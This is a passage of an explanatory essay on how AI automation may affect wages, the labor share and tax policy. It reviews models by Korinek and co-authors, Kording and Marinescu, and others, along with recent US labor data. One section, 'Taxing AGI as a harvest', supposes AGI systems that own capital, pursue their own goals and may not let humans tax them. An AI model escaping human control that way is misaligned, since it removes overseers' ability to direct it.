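Past automation created new kinds of work, and AI may do so too. Korinek and Suh reply that new jobs recombine old activities. Prompt engineering, for example, consists of deciding what one wants, writing instructions for an AI, and reading and judging the result. If machines can do all of these activities, they can also do any new job made out of them. This is a good answer for the time when machines can do every activity, but a weaker one for the decades before it, when new jobs could shift demand toward activities that only people can do. The model rules out this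 shift by fixing the mix of basic tasks, though Korinek's own scenarios to 2030 allow for new human tasks.

In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, the economics writer Noah Smith (2024) makes a different argument, based on comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. As long as computing power is limited, it makes economic sense to use AI where its lead is greatest and leave other work to people. Korinek answers that the principle guarantees gains from trade but does not determine how large each side's gain will be. Horses still have a comparative advantage over humans in some things, but the combustion engine destroyed much of their economic value. *On comparative advantage and AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that the principle does not guarantee adequate pay or enough jobs for everyone who wants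 one.

The worked example is consistent with both positions. At full automation, workers earn 1, which is what they would earn with no machines. They are no worse off trading with the owners of capital than working alone, but they have lost all their gains from that trade. If production also needs a fixed resource, such as land or minerals, workers can earn less than 1, because they have to compete with machines for it.

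Smith's claim is also more modest than his headline. When he republished the piece on his blog, Noahpinion, two years later, he stressed that plentiful, well-paid jobs were possible rather than guaranteed. That outcome depends largely on whether computing power stays scarce. Korinek and Suh expect any shortage to be temporary, because high returns on compute attract investment until compute earns no more than other capital.

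The model already accounts for a further reason for doubt, that tasks AI cannot do may become bottlenecks for everything else, because its elasticity between tasks is below one. Stronger bottlenecks delay the fall in wages but make it steeper. With ten units of capital per worker and an elasticity of 0.2, the wage peaks at nearly seven times its starting level when machines can do a little over 80 percent of tasks. By the time they can do 91 percent, it has fallen about 85 percent from that peak.

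### Physical work as a lasting bottleneck

By definition, AGI removes every bottleneck of this kind. In the Brookings working paper *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, Kording and Marinescu (2025) examine what happens if AI automates only the work that people can do remotely, which they call the intelligence sector. The physical sector, which includes surgery and classroom teaching as well as manual labor, still needs people. The two sectors complement each other, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.6, because better intelligence work doesn't replace physical work. A better recipe, for example, still needs a cook.

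In their baseline, wages rise and then fall, as in the worked example above, even though machines never learn to do the remaining human work. Wages fall because displaced office workers move into physical jobs, where more and more people share a fixed amount of equipment. Early on, cheap intelligence raises physical workers' productivity enough to outweigh this crowding. Marinescu warned in Business Insider's *The AI pay boost could peak sooner than you think, professor says* that wage growth may slow once AI has automated about a third of cognitive tasks.

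The fall in wages depends heavily on the parameters. Kording and Marinescu chose two of them, the weight of the physical sector in output and the weight of capital within that sector, specifically to illustrate a rise and fall in wages. If the physical sector's weight is 0.35 instead of 0.20, wages rise throughout. In the baseline, wages also don't fall if the stock of AI keeps growing, even if it doubles only every two years.

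The two models differ most on growth. In Kording and Marinescu's baseline, output levels off however much AI the economy adds, because labor and physical capital are fixed. In Korinek and Suh's model, investors can build machines for any automated task, so growth can continue at 18 percent. Korinek's 2024 paper assumes that robots able to do any physical work will arrive soon after AGI. If those robots take decades to arrive, Kording and Marinescu's model is probably the better guide until then.

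### Wages and the labor share so far

The US labor share fell to 52.8 percent in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. It changed little in the third quarter. The labor share was 63.9 percent in early 2000, as Crosby (2026) notes in *A new low for American workers*.

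Most of that decline came too early for modern AI to have caused it. A chart in Phillips (2026), *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, shows that the share has mostly been between 54 and 57 percent since 2010. GDN Online lists weaker unions and globalization among the causes of the long decline. The economist Gregory Daco, cited in Roytburg (2026), *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low*, says that even the recent productivity gains predate AI.

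Average pay has not collapsed. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) reports that real hourly compensation rose 1.3 percent over the four quarters of 2025. Quartz (2026) reported that it then fell at an annual rate of 1.4 percent in the first quarter of 2026, while productivity was 2.8 percent higher than a year earlier. If the five-year AGI scenario had begun when Korinek published it in December 2023, wages would be collapsing about now. That timetable looks wrong, although the scenario could still begin later.

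The measured effects on exposed occupations are also mild. Kording and Marinescu cite a 2025 study by Hampole and co-authors, which found that AI reduced demand for workers in exposed jobs but that higher demand elsewhere largely offset the loss. The employment share of some less exposed jobs, such as food preparation, fell because firms that did not use AI grew more slowly. In Kording and Marinescu's baseline, automation can lower wages only if it pushes a larger share of workers into physical jobs, so these results suggest that AI was still raising average wages. However, the results come from earlier AI systems. In April 2026, Tawil's *The AI Labor Debate* still treated hollowed-out jobs, gradual change and entirely new jobs as possible outcomes.

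These figures cannot yet test Korinek and Suh's long-run claims, partly because AI has automated so little. The mid-2026 inputs to Korinek's scenarios imply that people use AI for only about 1.4 percent of human tasks. The model's early predictions also barely depend on whether AGI is possible. Wages rise at first in both the business-as-usual and 20-year AGI scenarios, and diverge only as machines approach the most complex human tasks. Tracking how many of those tasks AI still cannot do, and whether the people who do them keep getting raises, would provide better evidence.

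## What to do about work and taxes if labor loses value

If wages collapse, someone has to decide who gets the machines' output. Korinek addressed this problem with Megan Juelfs in a paper on work and with Lee Lockwood in a paper on taxes. In both, he and his co-author look for the policies that maximize total well-being, so their advice depends on that goal as well as on the economics.

### Three concerns about work

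Korinek and Juelfs start with three concerns. The first is that technology lowers wages while output rises. The second is that machines become able to do any job, so production no longer needs people. The third is that machines do every job for less than it costs to keep a person alive, so even if jobs still existed, none would pay enough to live on.

The third could follow the second within decades. If the cost of replacing a worker starts at $1 billion and halves every two years, it reaches $1,000 in about 40 years. Wages could fall below subsistence while some human work remains essential. Korinek and Juelfs imagine an economy in which someone must switch on the machines each morning but there is little other work for people. Savings would not last long, since the median American family's net worth covers only about two years of income.

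### Who should stop working first

Suppose machines and two bakers make bread. The fast baker can add 60 loaves a day and the slow baker 20. Each baker's well-being is the natural logarithm of the loaves he gets, minus 0.4 if he works that day. A planner decides who works and splits the bread equally, because an extra loaf is worth more to whoever has less. The numbers are invented, and the best choice in each row is in bold.

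| Loaves made by machines | Total well-being if both work | If only the fast baker works | If nobody works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | **7.02** | 6.98 | 4.61 |
| 40 | 7.39 | **7.42** | 5.99 |
| 300 | 9.69 | 9.99 | **10.02** |

As the machines make more bread, the slow baker's 20 loaves stop being worth a day of his time. The fast baker should keep working long after that, because he bakes three times as much in a day. In the middle row both get 50 loaves, but the slow baker also has the day off, so he is better off.

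A slow baker who owns no machines has to work for a living, however much bread the machines make. If welfare goes only to people who work, he can't afford to stop. Korinek and Juelfs want benefits without that condition. They argue that these would also help people who stay in work, because employers would have to offer better pay and conditions to attract them.

The planner's solution ignores incentives. If the planner can't tell who is fast, the fast baker can pretend to be slow and get the same bread without working. Korinek and Juelfs accept that no government could reach this ideal, so it only shows a direction for policy.

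Some people will also reject the equal split on principle. Korinek and Juelfs reply that Americans at the 90th percentile of the distribution consume about four times as much as those at the 10th. If the value of an extra dollar falls with the square of consumption, a planner who chose that outcome would have to give the richer group's well-being 16 times the weight. This is a good reply to a utilitarian, but not to someone who thinks people deserve what they earn.

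### What people get from work besides pay

Work also gives people structure, company and a sense of purpose. In Korinek and Juelfs's model, someone who enjoys a job enough should keep it even if it produces nothing of value. The first people to stop working should therefore be those who produce little and dislike their jobs.

An unconditional income lets each person choose whether to work. Korinek and Juelfs would subsidize work only if people would otherwise do too little of it, either because their work benefits others, for example by keeping society stable, or because they underestimate how much it benefits them. They doubt that a society could agree on the size of these effects. They also point out that unemployment makes people miserable while retirement, on average, makes them happier, so part of the harm of unemployment may come from social expectations.

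Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, cite evidence on both sides of whether work itself improves well-being. Hetschko and co-authors found that long-unemployed Germans became much more satisfied with life when they retired, although they had no more work than before. But in a refugee-camp experiment by Hussam and co-authors, a job improved well-being more than cash alone, and two-thirds of those employed were willing to keep working for a while without pay. They knew they valued work, so they needed job offers rather than a requirement to work, and a basic income alone would not have provided those jobs.

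Matthew Weinzierl of Harvard Business School would go further and pay people to work. In his comments on a draft of the tax paper (Weinzierl 2025, *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*), he suspects that a universal basic income (UBI), a regular payment to everyone, would do little to help societies adjust. He suggests large negative tax rates, which means the government would top up what people earn, including from meaningful tasks that pay little today. He calls this an intuition. He and Korinek disagree mainly about whether people with a secure income would choose to work less than is good for them.

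A large UBI would also be expensive today. Dynan and colleagues calculate that giving every American $15,000 a year would cost over $5 trillion, nearly as much as all federal spending apart from defense and interest. Korinek and Juelfs agree that targeted benefits work better for now. They would start with a small UBI and tie it to the part of national income that does not go to labor. In Korinek's extreme scenario for 2030, that part is about 80 percent larger than it would be without AI, so the payment would grow as workers came to need it.

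### From taxing wages to taxing consumption

About three quarters of US federal tax revenue comes from labor, according to Korinek and Lockwood. In what they call the first stage of the AI transition, labor's share of income shrinks, but humans still consume most of what the economy produces. The most that a labor tax can then raise, as a share of output, is

maximum revenue = s / (1 + ε × s)

where s is the labor share and ε measures how strongly people cut their hours when their after-tax pay falls. With ε = 0.5, the maximum is 46 percent of output at a labor share of 60 percent, but under 10 percent at a labor share of 10 percent. All US taxes together now raise about 25 percent of GDP. Once the labor share fell to 29 percent, a labor tax could barely match that, and only at a rate of 87.5 percent.

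Korinek and Lockwood would replace the lost revenue mainly with taxes on consumption, because these do not penalize saving. Suppose someone has $100 and can earn 5 percent a year. Under a 25 percent consumption tax, the $100 buys $80 worth of goods today. If saved for 20 years, it grows to $265, which buys $212 worth. Saving multiplies what the person can buy by 2.65, the same as with no tax. A 20 percent tax on investment income would cut the return to 4 percent and the multiple to 2.19. People would then save less, and the economy would build fewer machines.

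This is why Korinek and Lockwood would not tax productive AI capital. Owners of AI companies would still pay tax when they spent their profits. But an unexpected rise in consumption taxes is partly a tax on existing wealth, including the savings of retirees who already paid tax on their wages. The proof also assumes that people can borrow freely. And if evasion keeps consumption taxes too low to fund enough redistribution, Korinek and Lockwood accept some tax on ordinary investment returns.

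In Korinek and Lockwood's model, the government returns consumption tax revenue as equal payments to everyone. This makes the system as a whole progressive, even though consumption taxes have a reputation for hurting the poor, who spend most of what they earn. A government could also tax each person's income minus savings, at rates that rise with spending.

They would tax rents heavily even now. A rent is a return above what it takes to get someone to invest. If a company would build a data center for an 8 percent return but earns 20 percent, a tax on the extra 12 points does not stop the project. Land, radio spectrum, satellite orbits, unique datasets and AI monopolies can all earn rents. But it is hard to tell a rent from a reward for risk. When an AI company makes a huge profit, the chance of such a profit may have persuaded investors to back it and ten others that failed.

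Weinzierl worries less about taxing capital. Most countries already tax it, and in a very rich economy some lost investment would matter little. He argues that taxes also make an economic system legitimate to its citizens, a benefit that Korinek and Lockwood's model leaves out. If AI made a few owners enormously rich, that benefit could easily outweigh the lost investment.

### Taxes on robots, computing power and tokens

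Korinek and Lockwood use the same distinction between consumption and capital to judge proposals for taxing AI. (Tokens are the small pieces of text that a language model processes.)

| Proposal | What it taxes | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Tax on digital services, such as a chatbot subscription | Consumption | Suitable for the first stage |
| Tax on tokens | Consumption, if only final users pay | Suitable for the first stage, with businesses exempt |
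| Tax on robot services, such as home cleaning | Consumption | Suitable for the first stage |
| Tax on owning robots | Capital | Mainly for the second stage |
| Tax on computing hardware | Capital | Mainly for the second stage |

The business exemption matters because a bakery that paid a token tax would use less AI and raise the price of bread to cover part of the cost, and the government would then tax the bread again. In the companion article, Korinek and Lockwood compare a tax on computing power to taxing steel during the Industrial Revolution.

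The working paper adds an exception that the article leaves out. Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz have argued that a tax on robots can steer companies toward technology that makes workers more productive, and that this benefit can justify some lost output when redistribution is costly. The same argument applies to taxes on computing power and tokens. The argument no longer holds once labor has lost most of its value, so the case for steering is strongest in the years when the article advises against taxing AI capital.

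Korinek and Lockwood also favor sovereign wealth funds, through which a government owns shares in AI companies. Such a fund earns little if AI disappoints, but it gives the public a share of the gains if AI transforms the economy and tax revenue from wages falls. Dynan and colleagues add that a fund that borrows to buy shares is making a leveraged bet, and that a fund limited to public stock markets may miss gains made while AI companies are still private.

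Windfall clauses are voluntary promises by AI companies to share exceptional profits. Korinek and Lockwood like them because they provide insurance without new taxes. The clauses offer weaker protection than shares, since a company would have the most reason to escape its promise just when the promise became valuable.

### Taxing AGI as a harvest

In the second stage, AGI systems own the capital and use much of the output for their own purposes, such as building more data centers. Taxes on wages and human consumption then leave most of the economy untaxed. Korinek and Lockwood compare the AGI's capital to a growing tree, because a government that taxes it too heavily now will have less to tax later.

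In the model, the AGI spends a fixed share of its resources on its own goals. The government takes a fraction τ of the rest for people to consume, and the AGI reinvests what is left. Let β be the weight that people give to well-being next year relative to this year. The best tax satisfies

(1 − β) / τ = β / (1 − τ)

The left side is proportional to the gain from taking slightly more each year, and the right side to the loss from slower growth. The solution is τ = 1 − β. If people value next year's well-being at 96 percent of this year's (β = 0.96), the tax is 4 percent. The table starts with 100 units of capital that grow by 20 percent a year before tax.

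| Weight on next year (β) | Tax | Human consumption in the first year | Human consumption 50 years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1% | 1.2 | 6,600 |
| 0.96 | 4% | 4.8 | 5,700 |
| 0.90 | 10% | 12 | 560 |

The government collects the 4 percent tax on the whole stock of capital, not just the profit, so in this example it takes 4.8 units out of a yearly gain of 20, or about a quarter. The simple formula assumes logarithmic well-being. If people care more about smoothing consumption over time, fast growth is a reason to consume more now, and in Korinek and Lockwood's example the tax rises to about 11 percent.

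Weinzierl asks why an AGI that humans do not control would let them tax it. The model does not explain this, because it assumes that the government can collect the tax. The result makes more sense for an AGI that a government or nonprofit runs for people's benefit. The formula then gives the share to pay out each year, and nobody has to force the AGI to pay.

### How much redistribution AI would require

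The economist Alex Tabarrok argues that the need for redistribution may be smaller than a falling labor share suggests. Labor income is GDP times labor's share, he writes in Marginal Revolution's *How Much Redistribution Will AI Require?* (2026), a summary of his own paper, so growth can offset a fall in the share. In Korinek's extreme scenario, for example, workers get 45 percent of an economy 1.32 times as large as it would be without AI. Their total income is about the same as without AI, when they would get 60 percent of the smaller economy (0.45 × 1.32 ≈ 0.60).

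The growth needed to keep labor income on its old path rises steeply as the labor share falls. If GDP per person would otherwise grow by 2 percent a year, it would have to grow by about 5 percent a year if the labor share fell to 45 percent after ten years, about 9 percent if it fell to 30 percent, and about 22 percent if it fell to 10 percent.

Tabarrok's total does not show the shift of income from cognitive workers to everyone else. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) reports that white-collar employment falls by more than 20 percent. Restoring cognitive workers' total pay would take about 9 percent of GDP, more than a third of the extra output. The total also depends on rapid investment. According to the website The State of AI, a footnote in the scenario paper describes a case in which capital is scarce and GDP rises 7.2 percent, but total labor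 income falls.

Tabarrok acknowledges the shift but thinks the adjustment would be easier than it looks. Over ten years, accountants can retire and young people can train as nurses. Governments have also funded large payments before. US unemployment benefits reached about 2.5 percent of GDP in 2020. He also suggests moving taxes from labor to consumption. At a labor share of 45 percent, moving taxes worth 5 percent of GDP would leave workers better off by 2.75 percent of GDP. But the wage-tax cut would go to everyone with a paycheck, including the nurses whose pay has risen. An accountant without a job would pay the higher consumption tax and get no wage-tax cut.

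His argument works best while people still do many tasks that machines cannot. If wages collapse, growth alone will not restore labor income. Trammell and Patel (2025) expect full automation to bring ever-rising inequality, with the most patient investors' descendants owning almost everything. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht replies that accumulation can make capital income dwarf labor income only if the return on capital always exceeds depreciation plus what savers demand for waiting. Korinek and Suh's parameters easily meet that condition, but they are assumptions.

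### What growth would do for the federal budget

Dynan and colleagues estimate how milder scenarios would affect the US budget. Their baseline is a Congressional Budget Office projection that already includes a small boost from AI. In that projection, federal debt rises over 30 years, from 101 percent of GDP in 2026 to 175 percent.

| Extra GDP after 30 years | Fall in the number of workers | Who gets the extra income | Debt compared with the baseline |
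|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | None | Everyone, in proportion to income | 39 points lower |
| 16% | None | The richest fifth | 49 points lower |
| 16% | 2% | The richest fifth | 49 points lower |
| 35% | 6% | Capital owners in the richest fifth | 49 points lower |

The last scenario has twice the extra productivity growth of the others but lowers debt no more than the two above it, because the United States taxes capital income lightly. Dynan and colleagues estimate a tax rate of about 15 percent on the extra capital income, compared with 25.9 percent on the richest fifth's income overall. If some of the gains went to high earners' wages, debt would be 94 points lower.

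This supports Korinek and Lockwood's warning about the tax base, but it also shows a drawback of their advice. Dynan and colleagues put the US tax on ordinary returns from new investment at about 10 percent, and the tax on existing assets and excess profits at 28 percent. This is already close to what Korinek and Lockwood recommend. Without a new consumption tax, the government would collect little from a boom that mostly enriched investors.

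Even the improvement in the table may not last. In the first scenario, 30 of the 39 points come from benefits and public services growing more slowly than the economy, and Congress has usually not let that happen for long.

Dynan and colleagues suggest starting small versions of useful programs now, such as a modest wealth fund or help for people who have to take lower-paid jobs. Congress could also decide in advance that the government will start buying stock if capital's share of income passes a certain level. Waiting for proof would allow better-targeted policies, but by then the people who had gained most might be powerful enough to block them.
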